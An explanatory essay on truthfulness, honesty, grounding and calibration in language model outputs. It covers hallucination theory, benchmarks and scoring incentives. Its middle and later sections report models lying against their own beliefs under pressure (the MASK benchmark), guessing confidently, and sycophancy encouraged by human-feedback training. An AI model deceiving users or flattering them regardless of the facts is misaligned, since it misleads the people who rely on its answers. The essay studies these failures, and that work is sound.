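# Truthfulness and Grounding in Language Model Outputs, and How They Differ from Bias and Fairness

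## What it means for a model's output to be true, honest, grounded or unbiased

Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text. Much of that text consists of plain statements about things like someone's date of birth, the outcome of a court case or the right dose of a drug. Readers tend to treat these statements as claims about the world, as they would a sentence in an encyclopedia. But the model produces them by estimating which words are likely to come next, and some of them are false. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who had to pay a $5,000 fine after they submitted legal research containing non-existent cases from a model, believing the cases were real.

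Does anyone commit to the truth of a sentence that a language model produces, or is the sentence only a likely continuation of a text? What would a developer have to add for the sentence to rest on evidence, or on the world itself? Is calling a model biased the same complaint as saying it gets things wrong? Several of the words in these questions have two meanings, and writers on the subject don't always say which one they intend.

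### How a model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling step then picks one, usually favouring the likelier tokens, and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability is on "Paris". After "Her birthday is on", for a person who hardly appears in the training text, hundreds of continuations may be about equally likely, and the sampling step still picks one. Nothing in this process looks up the date unless the developer has attached a search tool.

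The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. The resulting base model takes on the errors and outdated information in that writing along with the knowledge, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* points out. Post-training, which is everything that comes afterwards, turns the base model into an assistant. For example, developers have people rate its answers, or give it tasks that they can score, and adjust it towards whatever earns high marks. A base model given a question may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would, while an assistant answers it.

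### One birthday, four answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Plausible, confidently stated falsehoods like these are usually called hallucinations. The spread of dates is roughly what one would expect if the model gave no single date much more probability than the others.

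Researchers use separate terms for the different ways an answer can be bad. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Truthfulness means avoiding false statements, regardless of the model's internal view. Honesty, in the narrow sense common in AI research, means that an output matches that internal view, whether or not the view is true.

The distinction between truthfulness and honesty, as AI researchers now use it, comes from *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021), which proposes standards to keep AI systems from lying. In a call for research projects, Evans gave the example of a system that believes the Earth is flat. The system is honest if it says so. If it instead says the Earth is round to do better on science quizzes, it is truthful but not honest.

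Suppose now that someone asks a model for the birthday of a minor botanist, and the right answer is 12 October.

| What the model does | Correct answer? | Avoids falsehood? | Matches its internal view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lands on 12 October by luck | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, since it hardly has a view |
| Gives 3 July, the date it picked up in training | No | No | Yes |
| Gives 3 July to please the user, though it gives 12 October to a neutral question | No | No | No |
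| Answers "I don't know" | No | Yes | Yes, if it has no view |

Lucky guesses are a problem for any definition of honesty. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer honest when it names the value that is most probable given the system's own beliefs. They like this standard because a system with limited knowledge can always meet it, even though it cannot always be right. But the definition covers only answers that name a value. If a model spreads probability almost evenly over 366 dates, the most probable one may have only a half-percent chance, yet the model still counts as honest if it states that date without qualification. Evans would let an honest system assert only what it believes, and a model can hardly be said to believe a date it gives a half-percent chance.

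A model that withholds the date by saying "I don't know" is still making a statement, and that statement looks false if the model would answer "12 October" to a neutral question. The model could avoid making it by declining to discuss people's birthdays at all.

To catch a model that goes against its own view, a tester first needs some way of finding out what the view is. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, put the same factual matter to a model in two ways. One prompt gave it a reason to state something false. The other prompts asked neutrally, several times over, and a consistent answer to them counted as the model's belief. If the answer under pressure contradicted that belief, the researchers recorded a lie. For the models whose rates they listed, all from early 2025 or before, lies turned up in between 26.6% of the examples (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2).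 Across 27 models, those with more computing power behind their training held more correct beliefs, but they were if anything less honest. (Ren and colleagues use "accuracy" for the correctness of these beliefs, and not for the share of questions answered correctly.)

"Belief" here means only the answer a model gives consistently when it isn't being pressured, which is enough for the experiment. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. The same warning applies to "internal view".

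Evans and colleagues favoured truthfulness over honesty as the standard for developers to aim for, and *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) summarises their reasons. A system that only has to state what it believes has an incentive to adjust its beliefs to whatever it would benefit from saying, and it may also state falsehoods out of negligence. However, even the best human experts cannot fully meet the standard of truthfulness. Evans accepts this, and allows that a system might still count as truthful when it repeats an expert consensus that happens to be false. This seems sensible, though it shifts the standard some way from the facts towards the best available evidence about them.

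In their simple forms, both standards allow a speaker to mislead someone with the truth. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues borrow a case in which John asks Mary, whom he has recently started seeing, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before. Mary has said nothing that is false or that she disbelieves, yet her answer is plainly dishonest. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues conclude that honesty has to do with giving others reason to trust you, and that in this fuller sense it applies only to systems that can sensibly be treated as persons. Experiments probably rely on the simple sense because it is easier to test.

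### Abstention and calibration

Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. It comes in degrees. For example, the research survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) counts saying that one has no answer and then guessing as partial abstention.

A model that abstains on some questions can be more truthful than a more accurate model that answers them all. For example, one model might answer all of 100 hard questions and get 30 right, while a second answers 40, gets 28 right and abstains on the other 60. The first model is more accurate, at 30% to 28%, but it gives 70 false answers and the second gives 12. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues along these lines that perfect accuracy is impossible but hallucinations are avoidable, because a model can abstain on questions that no one could answer.

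To abstain when it should, a model needs some measure of how likely it is to be wrong. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model computes or states match how often it is right. In the standard illustration, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* credits to Dawid in 1982, it rains on about 30% of the days for which a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

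A language model's "probability" can mean the probability it computes for a string of words or a figure it states in its answer ("I am 70% sure"). Evans notes that the chance of rain next week differs from the chance of the string "Next week it will rain". A sentence can be improbable as text just because people rarely phrase the thought that way.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the stated kind. They gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on 1 April 2026. Each model had to pick one of four options and state a probability that it was right. The researchers scored the results with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better.

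Someone who picks at random and always states 25% confidence can expect a score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse than that, including several with reasonable accuracy. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 82.7%, was not the best calibrated. The gap is very small, however, since its score and that of the best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6, both round to 0.103.

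The Brier score measures both calibration and knowledge of the answers, so the blind guesser who states 25% confidence gets a mediocre score despite being perfectly calibrated.

### Two meanings of grounding

A "grounded" output can mean either of two things. Document grounding means that a text supports the output, either one the user supplied or one a search tool retrieved. A text supports a claim when anyone who accepts the text would have to accept the claim. World grounding is a connection between a model's words or internal states and the things they are about. Philosophers disagree about whether training on text alone can produce this connection.

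An example from Friedl and colleagues helps to separate the two. A system answers questions about the weather using reports of a weather station's measurements. The wind gauge jams and keeps showing "no wind". If the system answers "no wind", the report supports the answer, but the answer no longer depends on the wind. A capable system that learns of the jam will disregard the gauge and infer what it can from the temperature and rainfall. It may answer that a wind is blowing, which contradicts the report's wind reading but still depends on the weather outside. A simpler case is a program wired to a thermometer, whose output of "14 degrees" depends on the temperature although no document supports it.

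Truth is separate from grounding. The model that got the botanist's birthday right by luck produced a true sentence with neither kind of grounding, and the program with the thermometer will output a false sentence if the thermometer is off by three degrees.

The word "hallucination" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean a plausible falsehood, but Kalai and colleagues mention another common definition, which covers any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. The lucky birthday is a hallucination only under the second definition. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes the two faults using terms from earlier work. Factuality errors conflict with verifiable knowledge about the world, and faithfulness errors involve the supplied context or the instructions.

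Some theoretical work uses only the textual meaning. *Innovation* (2026) describes a mathematical framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala that defines a fact as a statement in the collection of documents from which the training text comes. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a mistake in Wikipedia would then be a fact, and a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks would be a hallucination. The definition makes proofs possible, but those proofs are about fidelity to a body of text, and they apply to truth only if we also assume that the text is correct.

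### Two meanings of bias

"Biased" is also ambiguous. To a statistician, an estimate is biased when it deviates systematically from the true value. ffrench-Constant and colleagues calculate a figure of this kind by subtracting a model's actual accuracy from its average stated confidence. They found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on questions about spatial reasoning and the wording of books, while Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on every type of question. That calculation doesn't involve groups of people. Social bias, which fairness research studies, is treatment or depiction of groups of people that is judged unfair or harmful, and it can occur without any false statements. If a model writes warm reference letters for men and merely correct ones for equally good women, every fact in the letters may be right, so checking the facts would not address the unfairness.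 A model that gets birthdays wrong equally often for everybody produces many falsehoods without singling out any group. If its wrong dates fall before the right one as often as after it, a statistician may find no bias in them either.

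## How next-word training favours plausible text over true text

During pretraining, software runs passages of text through a model, computes the probability the model gives to each next token, and changes the model's parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that really came next. The quantity that this process minimises is the loss. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, write out the standard version, which in slightly simplified notation is:

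loss = −(1/|S|) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

S is the collection of training texts, |S| is the number of texts in it, and the sum runs over every token xₜ of every text. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. The loss is therefore small for tokens the model rated as likely and large for tokens it rated as very unlikely. Minimising this loss means making the training text as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood.

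Everything in the formula is either a piece of text or the probability of a piece of text, and whether the text is true appears nowhere. Suppose ten documents contain the words "The capital of Australia is", and seven continue with "Canberra" and three with "Sydney". A model that gives Canberra probability q and Sydney the rest has an average loss of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q) on that word. The minimum is at q = 0.7, where the loss is 0.61. A model that gave Canberra 99% would be a better guide to Australia, but its loss would be 1.39. And if the Australian government moved to Sydney tomorrow, the loss on those ten documents would stay exactly the same, although the true and the false ones would have swapped places. (This is part of the reason some philosophers call such text "bullshit".)

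### Why so much of the text is true anyway

Pretrained models still get many things right, partly because people mostly write the truth about things like capital cities. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text will therefore usually name Canberra as Australia's capital.

The other reason is that many truths follow a pattern. A model could store "17 + 38 = 55" and millions of other sums separately, but one that has learned to add can predict them all, including sums missing from its training text. Wrong sums usually follow no such rule. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on contradictory data and found that they favoured correct answers, but that this depended on how compressible the errors were, not on truth as such. If that holds for large models, an error that follows a simple rule of its own should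 not be at a disadvantage to the truth.

Neither reason applies to a fact that is rare in the text and follows no pattern. For the *Nature* paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The letters stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain. All three answers look like the expansion of an acronym, and the first and third fit the initials.

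### From judging text to producing it

To explain such errors, Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts of some kind into two sets. The set V contains the valid texts, including "I don't know". The set E contains the errors, which for hallucination means every plausible text with at least one falsehood in it. They also assume that the training text contains no errors. This is unrealistic, but it rules out bad data as a cause of the model's errors.

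Some models never produce a falsehood, so the theorem can't be that every model errs. One example is a model that answers everything with "I don't know", and another is a model that recites its error-free training text word for word. But pretraining rewards predicting new text, and both models do that badly.

Kalai and colleagues then compare producing text with a task that looks easier, judging whether a given text is valid. Half the texts in this test come from the distribution behind the training text, so they are valid. The other half are drawn from the set of errors, E, with each error equally likely. To use any language model as the judge, a tester marks a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E, and marks it as an error otherwise. The misclassification rate is how often this procedure marks a text wrongly.

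Theorem 1 connects the two tasks:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model produces a text in E. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, and is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the cut-off and the total probability of those same texts in the training distribution.

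An example with 100 imaginary people shows how the terms fit together. Every text states one person's birthday, and each person comes up equally often. With 365 possible dates per person, V has 100 statements and E has 36,400. The training text covers only 80 of the people. Suppose the model gives each of those 80 birthdays the correct probability of 1% and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 7,300 possible statements about the other 20 people.

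Each of those 7,300 statements has a probability of 1 in 36,500, just under the cut-off of 1 in 36,400, so the test marks them all as errors and misclassifies the 20 that are true. These 20 make up 20% of the training distribution but only 10% of the test, because the other half of the test consists of errors. The theorem doubles this 10% to get 20%, then subtracts |V|/|E|, which is about 0.3%, and δ, which is zero because the model and the training distribution both have 80% of their probability above the cut-off. At least 19.7% of the model's output is therefore false. The actual figure is 19.9%, because a blind guess at a birthday is right one time in 365.

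The general proof works the same way. A calibrated model must give the texts below the cut-off the same total probability as they have in the training distribution. The valid texts among them can have at most 1/|E| each, so at most |V|/|E| together, and the rest must go to errors. Above the cut-off, the model produces each error with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice that error's weight in the test.

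The lower bound on the error rate depends heavily on δ. Suppose the model avoids guessing by putting all its probability on the 80 birthdays it has seen. Its error rate is then zero. The misclassification rate is still 10%, but δ has risen to 20%, because the model puts 100% of its probability above the cut-off while the training distribution puts 80% there. The lower bound is now negative, so it no longer constrains the error rate. However, this model would do terribly in pretraining, because it gives no probability to 20 true statements and its loss becomes infinite as soon as one of them appears.

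Kalai and colleagues also give a more general argument that δ will be small. Scaling all the probabilities above the cut-off up or down together changes the loss, and δ is the slope of that change at the point of no scaling. If δ isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so training hasn't yet minimised it.

### Facts that appear only once

The misclassification rate depends on the kind of fact. A model can learn to tell correct from incorrect spelling, but it can't tell a right birthday from a wrong one if the training text never mentions the person. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

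The rule uses facts that appear once in the training text because they indicate how much is missing from it, even though a model could memorise those facts themselves. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If you have read 1,000 birthday notices and 200 of them are about people who came up only once, there are evidently many people who rarely come up, and the chance that the next notice is about someone new is about 20%.

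The proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Its main step is to suppose that someone picks the answers to all the unseen questions at random after training. This changes nothing, since the model could not have depended on those answers. It shows that on unseen questions the "is it valid?" test can do no better than a coin toss on average.

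The exact bound subtracts some correction terms from the 20%, which are large for small collections. One of them is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, this term is about 12 percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate for birthdays is under 8% even if δ is zero. With 100 million examples, the minimum is about 18%. The supplement also describes a calibrated model whose error rate is hardly above the fraction of facts that appear once, so the bound can't be improved much for very large collections.

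Country capitals are at the other extreme. Almost all of them appear many times in the training data, so the fraction that appears once is about zero and the theorem gives no reason to expect errors. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely hallucinate about capitals or Einstein's birthday.

The result is less able to explain invented references to books and articles, which are among the best-known hallucinations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which proved an earlier version of the result, found no statistical reason for pretraining to produce false references, because most publications appear repeatedly, on authors' web pages and in other people's bibliographies. The non-existent cases that the fined lawyers submitted are probably closer to invented references than to false birthdays.

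Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor fit for storing titles, which a database does more reliably. Poor fit certainly explains some other errors. In their 2025 preprint, they asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Counting letters follows a simple rule, but the model works with tokens, which usually span several letters.

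### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 1 applies to calibrated, pretrained models. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek had all been through post-training when they expanded "PGGB", so the theorem doesn't directly explain their answers, though it does explain why pretraining left errors for post-training to correct.

It also doesn't show that hallucination is unavoidable. If a developer trained the model in the birthday example to say "I don't know" about the 20 missing people, its error rate would be zero and its δ would be 20%. Kalai and colleagues accept this, writing that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". Calibration here concerns the probabilities of texts, so an assistant that often abstains may still be well calibrated in the confidence it states. Adding abstentions to the training text isn't enough, because a calibrated model would then abstain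 about as often as abstentions appear in the text and guess the rest of the time. The *Nature* paper's proposed remedy, stating in each test question how errors will be scored, comes after pretraining.

As in Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, truth is not part of the mathematics. It enters only when a person chooses which texts to put in the set E, and that person could equally choose misspelt or rude texts.

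Miao and Kearns tested the single-occurrence result. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on film facts, varying how often they repeated the facts. As the share of facts appearing once went from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The prediction was right about the direction, but the rise was only half as steep as the rule of thumb suggests. This is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

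The researchers then deliberately made some models worse calibrated by repeating a small part of the training examples. In T5-Small, a small language model from Google, hallucination fell by about 40% when they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to today's assistants, late repetition increased hallucination and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. All of these models are tiny by current standards, the biographies they learned were synthetic, and the paper's two listed reviewers are Kalai and Vempala, whose theory it tests. The results give some support for the mechanism, but I would not read the percentages as forecasts for a large model.

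According to *Innovation*, a model that gives substantial probability to statements absent from its training text will very probably produce some false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More training text doesn't remove the problem by itself. The result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. This is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for sums, where a model that has learned to add can produce new statements that are correct.

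Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show that limited memory can cause errors even when a model has seen every fact and the data are perfect. In their setting, memory is the only constraint, and the model scores each plausible statement for how likely it is to be one of the facts. They prove that when facts are rare among plausible statements, the best strategy under the usual loss is to give all the facts high confidence and some falsehoods exactly the same confidence, rather than to forget some facts or become less sure of everything.

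The reason is that precision takes memory. By Guo and Li's formula, a system that accepts every fact and wrongly accepts a fraction ε of falsehoods needs log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. That is 6.6 bits for a 1% rate of false acceptance and 10 bits for 0.1%, and no finite number of bits brings the rate to zero. Guo and Li saw the same pattern in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on the ISBNs of real books. This may partly explain invented references, which the single-occurrence result leaves open. It also suggests why looking facts up helps, since the model then doesn't have to store them.

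Some work in computability theory proves that any language model will hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. Those inputs can still be a tiny share of the ones people actually enter, and *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination statistically negligible.

The sharpest published criticism targets the claim that incentives cause hallucination. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that the cause is the transformer, the network design behind current language models. On their view, a transformer only continues patterns, can't withhold output, and can't detect when it lacks the facts, so an external program has to check claims and block the unsupported ones. But "I don't know" is itself an output, and they grant that a model can learn to produce it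 as one more pattern. They doubt that it can do so at the right moments, which depends on what the model's internal states contain. Mácha, in *Language Without Propositions*, gives a related explanation, that current models have no internal representation of the kind of thing that can be true or false. Theorem 1 holds whether or not these explanations are correct, because its proof doesn't depend on the network's design.

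### Falsehoods that people repeat

Real training text is full of errors, and some of them are widely repeated. If most sentences about cracking your knuckles warn of arthritis, a good predictor of text will warn of arthritis too. Unlike in the birthday case, the model has plenty of text to learn from, but most of it is wrong.

In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a benchmark for such imitated falsehoods. It has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, worded so that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model they tested, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with a human baseline of 94%. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family, as one would expect if models that are better at predicting text are also better at predicting myths.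 But Lin, Hilton and Evans had discarded many draft questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, so the 58% doesn't measure how often it was right in general.

TruthfulQA matters less today. Kalai and colleagues noted in 2025 that post-training has reduced the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The questions have also been public for five years, and some developers' training sets included them. The well-known Open LLM Leaderboard used TruthfulQA at first, but Kalai and colleagues don't list it among the six tests in the later version. In January 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules could pick the right option in the multiple-choice version nearly 80% of the time without using the question. A high score on the old version is therefore weak evidence of truthfulness, and Lin, Hilton and Evans responded to the finding with a new one.

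### Separating "someone said X" from "X is so"

A next-word model trained on the sentence "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" becomes more likely to produce it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a different kind of system, which would treat the sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it. The proposal comes from LawZero, a nonprofit led by Bengio.

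Before training, a program would rewrite most sentences in the source material as records of who claimed what, where and when, for example "a health column of 3 May 1998 claimed that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis". Bengio and colleagues call these records communication acts. The plain form, "X is so", would be reserved for direct measurements, the results of computations, proven statements, and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate.

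The system would then learn to explain the records. For every recorded claim, the possible explanations must include that the claim is true, and can include others, such as that the columnist was repeating an old warning. A single fact can explain many reports from independent sources, and Bengio and colleagues expect this to favour the truth over a separate story for each report.

The finished system, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true, given the data and the system's prior assumptions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. If the Predictor worked as intended, it would give each possible date for the minor botanist's birthday a probability of about 1 in 365, rather than having to pick one.

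One worry is that outside mathematics and the formal sciences, almost everything in the training data would be a communication act. The system would then see few examples of the plain form in medicine or history, and might never learn to use it properly there. Bengio and colleagues reply that weighing "the claim is true" as an explanation gives the system practice with the plain form in every field, though they say experiments need to confirm this premise. The system can still be wrong when its data are thin or its prior assumptions are bad, and their definition of honesty allows for that. If every source repeats the same myth and no measurement contradicts it, the Predictor may well rate the myth as probable.

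The paper sets out requirements for the rewriting program but does not give a finished algorithm. Its main aim is to prevent an AI system from developing hidden goals, with truthful answers as a means to that end. If the program rewrote the readings of a jammed wind gauge as "there was no wind" instead of "the gauge showed no wind", the system would learn a falsehood in the form reserved for facts.

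## How later training and scoring change what a model is willing to say

Post-training gives the model a new target. Instead of predicting somebody else's text, the model now writes complete answers of its own, a person or a program scores them, and software raises the probability of answers that score well. Researchers call the score a reward. For a single question, training tries to maximise

average reward = Σ p(answer) × reward(answer)

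where the sum runs over all possible answers and p is the probability the model gives to each. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

A program can set the reward for arithmetic, or for code that has to pass tests. For most other questions, the reward comes from people. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer. The reward model can then score far more answers than people could read. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

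Truth affects the reward only as far as the rater or the program can detect it. A rater who knows that Canberra is Australia's capital will mark down "Sydney", even though three documents in ten said so. But a rater who has never heard of the minor botanist can't tell whether 12 October or 3 July is correct, and may find either date more helpful than "I don't know". Someone who asks about their own poem may prefer the answer that praises it. We should therefore expect post-training to remove many errors, but also to encourage confident guessing where raters can't check, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user regardless of the facts.

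### Fewer false answers from the same knowledge

Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and rarely abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it didn't answer the other 63.2%.

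When the question included an instruction to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, almost the same as o4-mini, so it didn't know less than the older model. Without that instruction, it avoided more than half of those false answers by declining to answer. Because these are two different models, the comparison can't isolate the effect of one training step. Still, GPT-5-mini withheld answers that it gave when asked to guess, and this difference in what a model is willing to say is the kind of change post-training makes. Kalai and colleagues also report that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, especially when it reasons before answering, but that it still hallucinates.

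On a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, however, o4-mini would come out ahead, at 20.6% to 16.0%.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer. Under plain accuracy, a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, so guessing earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns none. The model should guess even if it is only 1% sure, since 0.01 is still more than 0. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that if a grader gives only ones and zeros, and always gives abstentions a zero, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model's beliefs are.

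Now let a wrong answer cost 3 points. Guessing earns

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6

and abstaining still earns 0, so the model should abstain. For any probability p of being right and any penalty L, a guess earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero when p(1 + L) is greater than L, or in other words when p is greater than

t = L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. A model that is 60% sure should answer in the first case and abstain in the other two.

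A tester can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. If t is 0.75, a model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 points by guessing and get 0.75 by abstaining, so it still abstains.

Most influential tests have no such penalty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may score a hallucinated answer above an admission of uncertainty, because its graders use a ten-point scale on which an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Developers use test scores to choose their data, training methods and model versions, so Kalai and colleagues think the scoring makes hallucination persist even though techniques for reducing it exist.

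Developers can resist the incentive to favor guessing. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstains on most SimpleQA questions and loses accuracy by doing so. But developers have not agreed on how heavily to penalize errors. OpenAI's guidelines rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but this ranking doesn't settle whether a model that is 60% sure should answer. That depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less damage than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

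### Stating the penalty in the question

One proposed remedy is the open rubric, a scoring rule stated in the question itself. A model could then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when they do, as students do in exams with different marking schemes.

To test whether this would change developers' incentives, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple method for reducing hallucination on four leading models. The model answers a question twice, independently, then checks whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it outputs the first one, and if not, it outputs "I don't know". This method would have caught the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, but it can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

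When the question stated no scoring rule, the check cut wrong answers considerably. GPT-5's fell from about 44% of all questions to 14%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 28% to 9%. But it also threw out some right answers, so accuracy fell for all four models. The table gives accuracy with and without the check. The last two columns are for questions that included the rule that only correct answers earn credit.

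| Model | No rule stated | No rule, with check | Rule stated | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 71% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 50% | 51% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 49% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 46% | 47% |

The check no longer lowers accuracy in the last column, partly because the researchers used a different check there. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. With penalties of 1, 3 and 9 they used the original check, which also improved the scores.

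All four models without the check scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though each question included the scoring rule. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they remained far too confident.

Nobody trained a model on open rubrics in this experiment. The result shows that a developer who adopted the check would no longer lose points for it, but not whether developers would then build more cautious models. Ordinary users also rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. Someone who asks about a drug dose expects the assistant to work out for itself that a wrong answer would be harmful, and a test that always states the penalty doesn't measure that ability.

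### Accuracy and wrong answers in current models

AA-Omniscience, a widely used test from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, does penalise errors. It tests factual recall in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports each model's accuracy, net score and hallucination rate. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of one point per wrong answer. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those where it abstained or gave a partial answer.

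Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, and abstained or answered partially on about 9%. Of the 21% it didn't get right, it answered roughly 57% wrongly, which is its hallucination rate. The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be about six points higher or lower. Of the questions it tried to answer fully, it got about 13% wrong, not 57%.

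Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, which means that when it lacks the right answer, it almost always avoids giving a wrong one. But it can't be the most knowledgeable model. Versions of Fable 5.2 have the three best net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon gets at most about 66% of the questions right. LFM3-1.7B, which by its name has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%, so a model doesn't need much knowledge to abstain well.

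Which kind of model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. A hypothetical model that gets 60% of questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4% answers only 1.6% of all questions wrongly. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and the hypothetical model scores 58. With a penalty of 3, the scores are 43 and 55, and with a penalty of 9, they are −29 and 46.

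Models have improved quickly on this test. When GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model Artificial Analysis had listed, its accuracy was 57% and the highest net score was 33. Those highs have since risen to 79% and 67, which probably understates the progress because the company has removed questions that had become too easy.

### Telling customers what they want to hear

More knowledge doesn't remove sycophancy, because a model can have the right answer and still give the one the user would like. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) treat sycophancy as one form of what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", meaning speech produced with indifference to truth. This differs from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to contradict it.

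Their Bullshit Index measures this indifference. For each statement, p is the probability the model gives to its being true when it answers a multiple-choice question, and y is 1 if the model then claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims the opposite. The index is

BI = 1 − |r|

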